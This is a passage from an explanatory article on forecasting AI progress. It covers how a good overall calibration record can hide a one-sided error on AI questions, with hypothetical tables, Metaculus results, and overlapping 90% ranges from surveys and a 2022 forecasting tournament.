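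Todd's ranking of the groups needs some care because it covers a period of very fast progress. The people who expected the fastest progress did best, but they would have done so whether they had better reasons or were just more hopeful. The 421 people in the earlier survey also tended to expect fast progress, and half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. But that half forecast no better than those who expected it later. Forecasters of all kinds were also right that AI would not yet have much effect on economic growth or employment, so they did not underestimate every aspect of AI.

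### Good calibration that hides a one-sided error

A forecaster can have a perfect overall record and still be badly overconfident about one subject. Say that she has given 80% to 500 forecasts, with these results:

| | Forecasts | Came true | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and economics | 450 | 370 | 82% |
| AI | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Total | 500 | 400 | 80% |

Her calibration curve would show a point exactly on the diagonal, but anyone who relied on it to judge her forecasts about AI would trust them far too much.

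Something similar seems to have happened on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. According to an analysis that Open Philanthropy published in 2023, Metaculus users did better than chance on AI questions but worse than on the site's questions as a whole. They underestimated progress on tests of AI and overestimated other measures, such as computing power. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 questions for which users had given a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. About eight answers should have fallen inside these ranges, but only two did.

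A calibration curve also leaves out the direction of an error. If a forecaster says there is an 80% chance that AI will fail a test this year, and it passes, the curve records one wrong answer at 80%. It would record the same thing if she had given AI an 80% chance of passing and it had failed. To find a one-sided error, she can write down a middle estimate for each quantity, which she thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below. About half the results should be higher. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, five of the seven results were above the median forecast. At least that many would be above it by luck about 23% of the time if the questions were unrelated, so the count is no evidence of a general tendency to expect too little, although the forecasts for Cybench and revenue were far off.

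A forecaster's errors on one subject tend to go in the same direction because they share a cause. If she is wrong about how fast AI is improving, her forecasts of mathematics tests, coding tests and revenue will all be wrong. She may learn little more from making 50 forecasts about AI in a single year than from making five. Forecasting unrelated elections in 50 countries would test her calibration much better, but it would not reveal her mistake about AI.

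In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, because one person's error often cancelled out another's. But taking the median does not remove an error that nearly everyone shares.

### Ranges that must be too narrow

People usually learn that they were overconfident only once the answer is known, but sometimes a group's forecasts conflict, which shows earlier that some of them must be wrong. Carlini asked people about 30 questions on the future of AI. About half called for a probability, and the rest for a range that the person was 90% sure would contain the answer. He promised to email people once a year until 2030 to remind them of what they had said.

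Imagine that 100 people give 90% ranges for the score that the best AI system will get on some test in 2030:

| Range | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 40 |
| 40% to 80% | 20 |
| 60% to 90% | 40 |

If the score is 45%, the first two groups will be right, and if it is 70%, the last two will be. No score falls inside all three ranges. At most 60 people can be right, so at least 40 will be wrong, and this is certain years before anyone takes the test.

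One such question is not enough to show that people are overprecise. Even well-calibrated people miss 10% of the time, and many of them could miss together on a question where the evidence was misleading. But if the same thing happens on question after question, the group cannot reach a hit rate of 90%, whatever the outcomes are. The method does not show who is wrong, and in this example the 40 people who chose the highest range could all be right.

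Comparing forecasters with one another also cannot reveal an error they all share. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. The ranges overlap from 2035 to 2097, so comparing them doesn't show whether either is too narrow, though an arrival in 2028 would fall outside both.
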